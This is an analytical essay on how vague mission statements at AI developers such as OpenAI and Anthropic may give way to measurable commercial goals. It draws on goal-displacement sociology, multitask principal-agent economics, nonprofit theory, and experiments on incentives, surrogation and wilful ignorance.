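# Vague mission statements and the drift toward measurable commercial goals

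## What do missions such as "benefit all of humanity" promise, and why expect them to lose?

A mission statement is a short text that states an organisation's purpose. Most attract little notice, but those of the leading artificial intelligence developers attract more because of their scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, promises to benefit "all of humanity", and its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise much the same. All three are also large businesses or parts of one, and their managers can check revenue and user numbers every day.

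Critics expect mission drift, in which an organisation's actual priorities gradually move away from its stated purpose. A local history museum has drifted in this sense if it hires out its galleries for weddings, at first on Saturdays and then for most of the week, even if its trustees never voted to stop teaching history. One explanation is that an organisation will favour goals that everybody can check every month over a purpose that nobody can check that often. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, observes for the Associated Press that a company will probably find whatever public benefit it chooses much harder to measure than profit.

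### The texts

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Most American charities must describe their mission every year in a public tax return, and the tax authority can use that description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, collected and compared OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

| Year the return covers | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
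|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Drops the promise to share plans and capabilities |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Will build safe AI itself, where before it would help the world do so |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
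| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with one sentence |

The last edit was by far the largest. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission was still to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", free of the need for financial return, with the benefits spread "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". The 2024 return cut this to "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed that return in November 2025, a month after OpenAI had restructured its for-profit business. OpenAI had already used a version of the new sentence in its 2018 charter. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the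 words and the approach changed "to serve the same goal".

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, reads the deletions as a signal that OpenAI now ranks profit above the safety of its products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He adds that outsiders will find it hard to hold either the nonprofit's board or the company's board to account for safety, because neither organization's mission mentions it any longer.

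The deletion of "safely" from OpenAI's mission line is weak evidence of what its executives do. OpenAI still writes about safety on its website, and the same tax return that omits the word from the mission line later refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity". Its October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general also sets safety conditions, as Ebrahim acknowledges. The narrower point, that safety is no longer in the text a regulator would quote back at the board, is better supported.

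The other deleted phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," matters at least as much. It was the nearest thing in the text to a rule for choosing between money and mission. Yet as Ebrahim recounts, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and had taken more than $13 billion from Microsoft by 2024, all while the phrase was still in its tax returns. A defender could answer that OpenAI had capped Microsoft's profits, and that an organization can raise money without letting it determine decisions. Even so, OpenAI turned commercial under the more specific text, which is hard to explain by vague wording alone.

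Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. The eyewear company Warby Parker is also a PBC, and OpenAI's for-profit business has been one since 2025. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic's named benefit in 2021 was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and in later charters it was to do so "for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic kept that later purpose in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.

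Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, a for-profit corporation whose legal form includes no public benefit purpose. The laboratory's stated mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity".

### Vague, unmeasurable, broad

Suppose a charity pledges to vaccinate nine in ten children in one district against measles by 2030, and to fund nothing else until it has. The pledge specifies a beneficiary, an amount, a deadline and a rule for trade-offs. In 2030 anyone can check whether the charity kept it.

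OpenAI's mission to benefit "all of humanity" covers both a programmer who gets a cheap coding assistant and one who loses a job to it, but gives no way to choose between their conflicting interests. It sets no amount, so a trivial gain for everyone might satisfy it. It also sets no date, and people disagree about when AGI will have arrived or whether it already has. The 2024 text dropped what little of a trade-off rule there was. Anthropic and Google DeepMind add "responsibly", which suggests a limit but doesn't define one. Anthropic's legal form requires its directors to balance profit against the mission, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each.

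Managers can therefore describe almost any decision as service to the mission. OpenAI's accomplishments in its return for 2024 include an early showing of Sora, its video generator, to outside experts, and free access to o1-mini, a small model that it recommended to developers as "cost-effective". They also include a new safety committee, research on testing models for dangerous behaviour and a partnership with a national laboratory. Each may have done real good. But OpenAI could also have listed keeping Sora secret for another year, or charging for o1-mini and spending the proceeds on safety research. Because the mission fits both these choices and their opposites, it cannot have guided them.

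A goal can be vague, unmeasurable or broad, and these three faults are easy to confuse. A goal is vague when its meaning is unclear. Two people could agree on every fact about OpenAI's products and still disagree about whether the company had benefited humanity. A goal is unmeasurable when its meaning is clear but nobody can put a number on it. A diplomat who works to prevent a war knows what success would be but cannot count the wars that did not break out. A goal is broad when it includes many aims, even if each is clear and countable. A teaching hospital treats patients, trains doctors and runs clinical trials, and it has good figures on all three, but it still has to decide how to divide its money among them.

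"Benefit all of humanity" is vague, broad and hard to measure, and each fault needs a different fix. Better data helps with an unmeasurable goal but does little for a vague one, because someone must first decide what the words mean. A broad goal needs a ranking of the things it covers. Anthropic's rewording shows how a company can trade one fault for another. The 2021 text was broad, but it listed the fields in which to look for improvement. The later text has no list, and because it refers to the "long term", no one can check the results until much later.

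### The argument, premise by premise

Suppose a company must decide whether to release a model now or test it for two more months. Everyone involved supports the mission. Those who favour release can point to the sales that a delay would lose, while those who favour more testing believe it would be better for humanity, and may be right, but have no comparable figure. The argument that companies drift toward measurable commercial goals generalises from decisions like this one, and each of its steps could be false.

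1. People who make decisions get no feedback from the mission at the time they decide. The effects of a product on humanity take years to appear, mixed up with everything else that happens in the world. Evidence against this premise would be a finding about the mission that arrived in time and changed the decision, such as a safety test that stopped a launch. It would count only for the part of the mission that the test covered.

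2. Commercial measures, the numbers that track business success, do give feedback at that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, provides an example. When Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 came out at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent in three months, Mowshowitz judged the growth disappointing, and prediction markets put the company's value down by about 4 percent on the news. The premise would fail if such figures were as slow or as ambiguous as the mission. They do need interpretation: Mowshowitz considers both weaker models and a seasonal dip as reasons for the slowdown. But the dispute was over the cause of a number that everyone had. The premise also implies a date. A laboratory with nothing to sell gets few such numbers, so if measurement is the cause, drift should set in after the first products and not before.

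3. Organisations reward and discuss what they can count. The tax return itself leans this way. It requires a charity to describe its three largest programmes "as measured by expenses", and OpenAI duly reported $7,672,066 of spending on its programmes for 2024, to the dollar, while its account of the good they did is all prose. Pay rules and board minutes would be the place to look for contrary evidence. If staff won promotion for mission work that nobody could quantify as readily as for growth, and directors gave that work as much of their time, the premise would be wrong.

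4. Priorities therefore shift, although nobody decides to abandon the mission. Two quite different findings would tell against this. A company might repeatedly give up revenue for the sake of its mission, in which case there is no shift to explain. Or the shift might be real but deliberate. OpenAI's funding round of late 2024 looks more like the second: investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that, Ebrahim notes, would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit company. People negotiated that condition and signed it, which is hard to describe as drift that nobody chose.

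Between the third premise and the fourth, people often use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured. An exam mark is a proxy for what a pupil has learnt. Proxies are useful because without them a school would know little about its pupils. But according to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people are rewarded for moving it. If teachers' pay depends on exam marks, they will drill old papers, and marks will rise faster than learning does.

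For an AI company, the obvious proxy for benefit is use. People seldom keep using a product that does nothing for them, so the number of users is some evidence of how much good the product does. It is also a commercial measure. A team that tries to gain users need not be cynical, because it can sincerely believe that it is increasing the benefit to humanity. When gaining users does not increase that benefit, no one will be able to tell from the mission's wording.

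### Other reasons a mission might lose

The same drift could have causes largely unrelated to measurement. One is the need for capital. Altman called a stock market listing the "most likely path" for OpenAI because its technology requires so much money (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Another is that investors and employees hold shares, so they gain personally when the company grows. A third is competition. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, interviewed by Ortutay, asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink their models' guardrails as Chinese rivals offer models with fewer. The last is sincere belief. Kreps describes a Silicon Valley "bubble" whose members really think their work is for the good of humanity, and leaders who believe this would see growth as the mission itself.

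Whether a clearer mission would help depends on which explanation is right. If the mission loses because the company needs capital, a company with a precise, measurable purpose would give way to its investors just as one with a vague purpose does. If it loses because leaders equate growth with benefit, a clear measure of benefit might change their minds, or at least make the disagreement explicit.

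*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three companies because their legal structures differ, and concludes that all of them end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest. Lévesque attributes much of this to the cost of training and running AI systems. That is plausible, but all three companies also have similarly vague missions. The comparison includes no developer with the same costs and a precise mission, so either the costs or the vague missions could explain the result.

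## Why would a goal that can be measured crowd out one that cannot?

Sociologists described how organisations lose sight of their purposes decades before economists modelled it. Robert Merton's *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), one of the best-known early accounts, explains how officials who follow every rule can defeat the purpose of the rules. An office needs predictable staff, so it trains people to follow procedure and promotes those who do. After some years they value the procedure for itself and apply it even to cases that nobody foresaw when it was written. Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Richard Byrd over the South Pole. American officials refused Balchen citizenship because the law required five years' continuous residence in the United States, and he had been abroad with Byrd's expedition, even though the expedition was American.

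Sociologists call it goal displacement when a means or a by-product, such as rule-following or growth, becomes the goal. Balchen's officials had a clear rule whose purpose was easy enough to guess, so even a precise mission may not prevent displacement.

Warner and Havens (1968) argued in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* that goal displacement is more likely when a goal is intangible, meaning too vague for anyone to say what would count as reaching it. The staff of a farmers' association founded to improve rural life, for example, can't tell whether rural life improved this year because of them. They do know whether membership and the budget grew, and they may come to treat that growth as success. This is very close to the argument about AI developers, but it doesn't explain why people who sincerely want the goal would put their effort elsewhere.

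### Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

A measurable goal may crowd out an unmeasurable one simply because of the pay system, as Kerr (1995) argued in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, first published in 1975. One of Kerr's cases is an American insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayments but rarely about overpayments, so new clerks soon learned the office saying "When in doubt, pay it out!"

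The company's annual raises made things worse. An outstanding clerk got a 5 percent raise, an ordinary one 4 percent, and a grossly negligent one still got 3 percent. But a clerk who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise, so managers got good attendance rather than the good work they had hoped for.

Kerr also borrows a distinction between official and operative goals. An official goal, such as "All Americans are entitled to health care," is vague on purpose and offends nobody. An operative goal specifies where the money will come from and which other goals will have to wait. Kerr argues that politicians keep to official goals because voters punish candidates who talk about costs. "Benefit all of humanity" is an official goal, and a developer that named the people its products would hurt might also suffer for its candour. If so, a mission's vagueness is partly a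 result of the rewards a company faces, not only a cause of what the company does next.

Kerr lists several causes of such follies, including managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and their habit of rewarding whatever is most visible. Another is hypocrisy, where the people who set the rewards are getting exactly the behaviour they want, whatever they say in public. An outsider who sees only the rewards can't tell whether a company has made a mistake or never meant its mission. Kerr chose cases that fit the pattern, so they show that it exists in many fields but not how common it is.

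### The multitask model

Standard economic theory implied that employers should pay for results wherever they can measure them, yet most employees earn fixed wages. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by noting that most jobs contain several tasks. The multitask problem is that paying for one task makes people work harder but also shifts their attention to it from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on exam marks, for example, may neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the exams don't measure.

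A simplified version shows how it works. A manager chooses an amount of commercial effort, x, and an amount of mission effort, y, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

wx + my − ½(x² + y²) − gxy

- w is the reward for each unit of commercial effort. It includes bonuses, gains on shares and praise from the board.
- m is the manager's own commitment to the mission, the satisfaction that each unit of mission effort brings. Nobody pays it.
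- ½(x² + y²) is the cost of effort to the manager. The squares mean that each extra hour is more tiring than the one before.
- g is the degree to which the two kinds of work compete. If g is positive, more of one makes the other harder to do.

The manager adds mission effort until the cost of one more unit, y + gx, equals its value, m, which gives m = y + gx. The same reasoning for commercial effort gives w = x + gy. Solving the two equations gives y = (m − gw) / (1 − g²) and x = (w − gm) / (1 − g²).

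The table holds g at 0.5 and m at 1 while the commercial reward rises. The last column shows how much commitment the manager would need for mission effort to stay at 1.

| Reward w | Commercial effort x | Mission effort y | Total effort | Commitment needed to keep y at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.75 |

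Mission effort falls from 1 to 0 although the manager's commitment does not change. At a reward of 2, the manager does two units of commercial work, which means even the first small amount of mission work adds a burden of 0.5 × 2 = 1 per unit. This equals its value to someone whose commitment is 1, so the manager does none. The manager could truthfully claim to care about the mission as much as before, and would be working twice as hard.

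This result depends on g being positive. If g were zero, mission effort would stay at 1 whatever the reward. If g were −0.5, so that each kind of work made the other easier, mission effort would rise from 1.67 to 2.67 as the reward rose from 0.5 to 2. In an AI company, g is positive where product launches and safety tests need the same engineers and chips in the same week. A developer that defends its sales by saying they fund safety research is in effect claiming that g is negative.

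Measurement doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters because it limits what an owner can pay for. An owner who values both kinds of work still can't pay for mission effort that nobody can observe. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the owner can then use pay to encourage that effort only by rewarding the measured task less.

They also derive how much lower the commercial reward should be. In the example, each extra unit of commercial effort displaces half a unit of mission effort. If a unit of either kind is worth 2 to the owner, the best commercial reward is 2 minus half of 2, or 1. An owner who ignored the mission would pay the full 2 and get no mission effort. If a unit of mission effort were worth 3, the best reward would fall to 0.5, and the manager would do only mission work. These figures assume the owner measures commercial effort perfectly. If the measure is noisy and the manager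 dislikes risk, the best reward is lower still.

Under some conditions, it is best to offer no reward for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss home remodelling, where contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time even though delays are common and unpleasant. A builder offered one would hurry and give less of the attention to detail that no contract can specify. Commercial construction contracts often include such a bonus, they argue, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. Their proof that no bonus is best requires that the builder can shift attention freely between speed and care, that the job is worthless without any care, and that the builder will do some careful work without extra pay. The last requirement is the same as a positive m in the example.

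Besides changing how people are paid, an owner can forbid the competing activity. Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward, which is a kinder explanation of the rules that Merton's officials became attached to. An owner can also divide the jobs, so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and someone else does the rest. An AI company could assign safety testing to staff whose pay doesn't depend on sales. But whoever decides when to launch a model has to weigh the tests against the sales, so the company can't split that decision between two people.

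As evidence, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of American electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. They also cite fast-food chains, where franchise owners kept at least 90 percent of sales before costs, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus based on sales or profits. Both patterns fit the theory, but the studies did not measure the neglected task itself. Later experiments in laboratories and factories have tried to measure it.

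### Broad and fuzzy missions

Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem arises when a task cannot be measured. A mission such as OpenAI's is also broad and vague, and *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) argues that those faults do separate harm. The paper studies government agencies, where bonuses are small and officials work hard largely to impress the people who decide on their next job. It concludes that officials have weaker incentives when an agency has several missions, and weaker still when the missions are fuzzy, meaning that outsiders are unsure which one the agency is really pursuing.

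Tirole (1993) sketched the reasoning in *The Internal Organization of Government*. Suppose that an official's results on a task equal talent multiplied by effort, and that a future employer sees only the results. If the employer expects the official to work at the task, good results are a sign of talent, so the official has a reason to work at it. If the employer expects the official to ignore the task, the employer can learn nothing about talent from the results, so the official has no reason to work at it. Either expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. A government lawyer known for winning as many cases as possible gains little by choosing cases that make economic sense, because nobody will judge the lawyer on that.

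When the mission is vague, the official still concentrates on one task, but outsiders have to guess which. Tirole compares this to a student who can study either Latin or mathematics. If universities don't know which subject the student worked at, they can't give full credit for a good mark or full blame for a bad one, so the student has less reason to study. The exams in this example are perfectly good, so improving them wouldn't help, but making the choice of subject public would.

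Tirole (2023), in *Socially Responsible Agencies*, applies the argument to central banks and competition authorities that take on climate change and inequality. He argues that giving an agency more tasks usually reduces its total effort. It also gives the agency an excuse, because if it fails at one task it can claim, truly or not, that it was busy with another. Tirole accepts that a narrow mission can be wrong in an emergency, and defends central banks that went beyond theirs in a banking or sovereign debt crisis.

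A vague mission need not give way to revenue, because officials put their effort into whatever the people who matter to their careers are watching. According to Tirole's 1993 paper, lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission emphasised the legal side of a case and economists the economic side, perhaps because each wanted to impress their own profession. An AI executive who needs investors will probably care most about revenue, but a researcher who wants the respect of other researchers may not.

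A leader can also narrow a vague mandate. From 1898 Gifford Pinchot trained and managed the staff of what became the US Forest Service to look after forests. Otherwise, they might have just studied forests and taught people about their uses. Such focus can lead staff to neglect other tasks. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson's observation that diplomats, for example, take little interest in the security of their embassies.

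Tirole notes that an agency with many goals could be rewarded for their weighted total, much as a company is rewarded for profit, if every goal could be measured and had an explicit weight. But the Environmental Protection Agency must cut pollution at a "reasonable" cost to industry, and what is reasonable depends on technology, unemployment and the weather. The State Department's task of "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States" is about as hard to measure as benefiting humanity.

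Michael Jensen made a similar argument about companies in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001). He opposed the view that managers should serve everyone with a stake in the company, including shareholders, employees, customers and neighbours. Unless somebody sets the trade-offs between these groups, a manager can defend almost any decision as good for one of them. For example, raising wages helps employees, and cutting them helps shareholders or customers. Managers who cannot be held to any particular goal are free to pursue their own interests. The directors of a public benefit corporation are in much the same position.

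Jensen's solution was to give managers one goal, the long-run market value of the company. He accepted that this serves society only if the company doesn't harm outsiders or hold a monopoly, and he left those problems to government. Harm to outsiders is a large exception for AI developers, because the harms that worry critics most would fall on people who never bought the product. Jensen's explanation of the problem is more useful here than his solution. It shows how a vague mission frees managers from control, but they could use that freedom to pursue prestige or a favourite research project as easily as revenue.

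### The case for weaker profit incentives

Rival theories start from the same difficulty but lead to a quite different recommendation. Henry Hansmann (1980), in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, held that nonprofits exist because some kinds of quality are hard to observe. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives two examples: a donor who pays for famine relief abroad can't easily see whether the food arrived, and nursing care is hard to judge directly. A for-profit company could take the money and deliver less than it promised, which Hansmann called contract failure. A nonprofit can earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, so they have less to gain by cheating.

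Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer modeled this in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). The founder of a nursing home sells a place at an agreed price and then decides how good the care will be. Suppose cutting care would save $100, but the founder would dislike doing so as much as losing $60. In a for-profit home, the founder keeps the $100, so they make the cut. In a nonprofit, the founder can benefit from the saving only indirectly, perhaps through a nicer office or shorter hours. If those are worth only $40 to the founder, they don't cut care. Families who understand this will pay more for a place in a nonprofit home, so even a self-interested founder may choose to give up the right to profits.

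In terms of the earlier example, the nonprofit form lowers w, the commercial reward, without measuring care any better. Cutting w from 2 to 1 is enough to bring mission effort back from zero to 0.67. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend weakening the rewards for other tasks when one task can't be measured. Their model is therefore a poor argument for measuring missions if owners can weaken the commercial reward instead.

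Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) focuses on the other term, m. Some people care about what their employer does as well as what it pays. If an organisation hires people who share its mission, they will work hard for smaller bonuses, and competition between employers helps people find a mission that suits them. In the example, a manager with a commitment of 1.75 would keep mission effort at 1 even with a commercial reward of 2. But staff who joined for one mission may resist a necessary change to it.

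Matching also requires applicants to know what they are joining. "Benefit all of humanity" could attract two strongly committed engineers, one who wants to release medical tools as fast as possible and another who wants every release held back for more tests. A vague mission may therefore weaken the motivation that is supposed to make up for the lack of measures. Besley and Ghatak's mechanism seems to require a clear mission, even if progress toward it cannot be measured.

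Valentinov (2006), in *Toward an Economic Interpretation of the Nondistribution Constraint*, describes the nonprofit form as a way to remove the profit motive so that an organisation can serve people's nonmonetary motives directly by adopting a mission. But the form may do less than its defenders hope. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies, and objects to comparing what nonprofit and company managers would gain from cheating. The objection is strong because a nonprofit manager with little to gain may also have little to lose, and will still cheat if the gain exceeds the loss.

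Weak profit incentives can also lead to waste. *Agents Without Principals* points out that a nonprofit without shareholders to demand profits can become inefficient, or spend money on activities that its supporters would refuse to fund if they knew about them. The waste might cost more than the profits a company would have paid out. This too is a failure to serve the mission, and it is hard to detect because there is no measure of how well the mission is served.

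### The assumptions that decide between them

Weaker profit incentives help only if somebody already cares about the mission. If the manager in the example does not care about it (m = 0), the manager does no mission work at any level of reward, and a lower reward only means less work. Kerr accepts that some employees do their jobs well without any formal reward, but calls their employer a "fortunate bystander". Measurement is more useful where commitment is weak, because it lets an employer pay for work that staff would not do for its own sake.

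The case for better measurement assumes that the people who set the rewards want both goals achieved. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the owner wants both tasks done but cannot pay for one of them because it cannot be measured. Investors who want only a financial return would not reward benefit to humanity even if they could measure it perfectly every month. The measurement would then help only if a regulator, a court or a group of trustees had the power to act on it.

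The measure would also have to cover most of the mission. Suppose an AI developer could count only one part of its safety work, the number of dangerous answers its staff removed from a model, and paid them for that number. Counted safety work would then crowd out the rest, which is the multitask problem again, this time within the mission. Goodhart's law would also apply to the count. Hansmann's approach looks better where a measure can cover only a small part of the mission.

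But someone has to be able to lower the commercial reward. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit business are public benefit corporations, which may pay profits to shareholders, so they lack the ban on such payments that Hansmann's argument depends on. OpenAI's earlier cap on investors' profits was much weaker than a ban because it left the incentive at full strength until investors reached the cap. If a developer depends on outside capital, its investors may not accept weaker incentives. In that case, the price of chips and the terms of the next funding round determine the size of the commercial reward, w.

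Both remedies also assume that the two kinds of work compete, but whether they do can depend on how far ahead a manager looks. A safety test that delays a launch reduces sales this quarter. If the test stops a product that would have driven customers away, it also protects next year's sales and so serves both goals.

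## What have experiments found about vague goals and the measures that stand in for them?

The multitask model predicts that a bonus for output will reduce any aspect of quality that nobody checks. Employers can rarely test this, because if they could see the loss of quality, they could also pay to prevent it. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, tested it by hiring inspectors the workers didn't know about.

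### Paying for one task and not the other

Hong and colleagues studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, in south-eastern China, who packed clocks and alarms or did simple assembly. The factories counted each worker's output, but they checked at most 5 percent of the goods and didn't record who had made the faulty ones. After a few hours of ordinary work, each worker spent about a day with a bonus and about a day without one. The bonus paid for every unit above an hourly target and came to roughly 40 percent of normal pay. On the other day, workers got only a letter encouraging them to work hard. Half the workers had the bonus first.

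Workers produced 16.2 percent more with the bonus than with the letter alone, and their defect rate was an estimated 72.4 percent higher. The defect estimate needs some care because a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, which makes percentage changes hard to calculate. In the raw averages, workers made 1.2 percent of all possible mistakes with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The factories still benefited overall because the extra output outweighed the extra defects. That trade-off is acceptable in clockmaking, but not where a single missed defect can do more harm than months of extra output are worth.

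Nearly all of the effect came from workers on a fixed hourly wage, whose output rose by 29 percent and whose defect rate almost doubled. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 percent more, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues (2018) kept this result in the published version. Piece-rate workers' ordinary pay already favoured speed, so they may have been taking little care even before the bonus, and the result doesn't show that they were careful. An AI company whose staff own shares is probably similar, so one more commercial bonus might change little there.

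The letter alone raised output by about 9 percent over ordinary work. It caused no significant rise in defects once Hong and colleagues allowed for differences between workers. Evidently the workers could go somewhat faster without becoming careless, at least when they weren't paid for speed.

People may keep up the parts of a job that earn no bonus if others can see how well they do them. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, workers could earn a bonus for quantity on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality didn't suffer. Hong and colleagues also cite a study of an economics journal that paid referees to send in their reports on time. The referees' advice to the editor, who knew their names, was as good as before, but their anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

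Fehr and Schmidt (2004), in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model*, tested what happens when an employer can see both tasks but can write only one into a contract. Students in Munich played employers and employees for ten rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. The employee chose an effort from 1 to 10 on each task, and the employer earned ten times the product of the two numbers. Ten units of effort were therefore worth 90 to the employer if the employee split them 9 and 1, and 250 if split evenly. The employer could either pay a piece rate for the task that could go in the contract or promise a bonus that nobody could enforce.

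| | Piece rate | Voluntary bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 330 offers | 19% | 81% |
| Average effort on the contractible task | 8.95 | about 6 |
| Average effort on the other task | 2.75 | about 6 |
| Average total effort | 11.70 | 12.05 |
| Employer's average profit, in tokens | 67 | 237 |

Employees worked about equally hard under both contracts, but the piece rate led them to put too little of their effort into one task. Some employers tried to correct this by adding a generous fixed wage to the piece rate. They had to pay about 62 extra tokens for each additional unit of effort on the neglected task, which left them worse off on average.

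The voluntary bonus depended on trust, which sometimes failed. A quarter of the employees who accepted a bonus contract made the least possible effort on both tasks. In 45 of the 175 cases where an employee put in a total effort of 10 or more, the employer paid no bonus. The employers also chose their own contracts, so those who preferred piece rates may have differed from the others in ways that affected the comparison. Above all, every employer could see exactly how hard the employee had worked on each task. A board could likewise use its judgement to reward a chief executive for candour about a failed safety test, but not for benefits to humanity that it cannot observe.

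### Mistaking the measure for the goal

The factory workers cut quality even though they knew it mattered. Surrogation is a different failure, in which people come to treat a measure as if it were the goal it represents. Suppose a hotel chain wants its guests to feel welcome and tracks how quickly they check in. One manager rushes guests to earn a bonus, knowing that they dislike it. Another has come to believe that welcoming guests means checking them in quickly. Ending the bonus would probably stop the first manager from rushing guests, but perhaps not the second.

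In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) ran two experiments on how pay affects surrogation, the use of a measure in place of the strategy it represents. Managers tended to do this when their pay depended on the measure, and did so less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategy, plausibly because several measures sometimes disagree. If a hotel's check-in times improve while complaints rise, its manager has to ask what both measures were meant to show.

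Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* that helping to choose a strategy also weakens surrogation, presumably because those who took part remember what the measure was for. An AI developer's founders may therefore be less likely to confuse the number of users with benefit to humanity than a product manager who joined later and inherited a target for user growth.

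Measures may have an advantage over the goals they stand in for just because they are concrete. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* compared people's brain responses to phrases describing measures and phrases describing strategy. Regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active for the measures. This fits the idea that a number is easier to think about than the purpose behind it. But brain activity can't show how much a manager would sacrifice for the number.

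Surrogation complicates the case for mission measures, because a company that adopts a single measure of benefit and ties pay to it may replace a vague purpose with a mistaken one. If Choi and colleagues are right, the company would do better to use several measures that can contradict each other.

### Choosing not to know

People may also use uncertainty about the effects of their choices as an excuse. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in 2007 with a game described in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review by Grossman and Hua (2025). Participants chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, and their choice also determined whether a stranger got $1 or $5. Taking the $6 left the stranger with $1 in one version of the game and $5 in the other. Participants didn't know which version they were playing but could find out for free by clicking a button, and 44 percent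 made their choice without clicking.

Later studies have mostly confirmed the result. *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors* (Ahumada, Chen and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with 213 usable participants, compared with 35 in the original, and found an effect of similar size. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) found the same pattern in a double-blind version, which suggests that people want to look fair to themselves as well as to the experimenter. The meta-analysis *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people and found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when everyone received it.

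The size of the effect depends heavily on the setting. In the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua compared, between 16 and 73 percent of people stayed ignorant. Some studies, including one with Norwegian participants, found no effect, and some participants may not have been paying attention. Small changes to the procedure also matter. In one of Grossman's experiments, far fewer participants stayed ignorant when they had to say whether they wanted the information, and fewer still when they would see it unless they declined. A company could apply the same idea by sending safety results to its directors automatically.

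The game is only loosely comparable to a vague mission, because its participants knew what fairness required and lacked only a fact, which they could get with a click. There is no similarly easy way to find out whether a new model will benefit humanity. The experiment is more like deciding not to run an easy test, or not to ask what the test found.

An experiment by Christine Exley, which Ahumada and colleagues also repeated, is closer to the choice between uncertain public benefit and certain revenue. Participants put a value on a donation that a charity might or might not receive. They valued this risky donation less when the alternative was certain money for themselves than when the alternative was a certain donation. The gap was 9.8 percentage points in the original and 4.7 in the replication. The donation was equally risky in both cases, so dislike of risk can't explain the difference.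 A manager who sincerely thinks the social benefits of a delay are too speculative might judge them less strictly if the delay cost nothing.

Ahumada and colleagues found no link between the excuses a person used in different games. For example, people who avoided information were no more likely to use risk as an excuse. This may mean that the situation matters more than character, although people may also limit how many excuses they use in front of one experimenter. If the situation matters more, a developer can't rely on hiring conscientious people to solve the problem.

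### Specific targets and vivid purposes

Psychologists have tested vague goals most directly by telling people to do their best. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the modern theory of goal setting, reviewed this work in *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002). In the meta-analyses they cite, people with specific, difficult goals outperformed people told to do their best by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, so the average person with a target would beat roughly 66 to 79 percent of the people without one. The advantage was smaller on complex tasks. Locke and Latham attribute the advantage to the wide range of results that people can count as their best.

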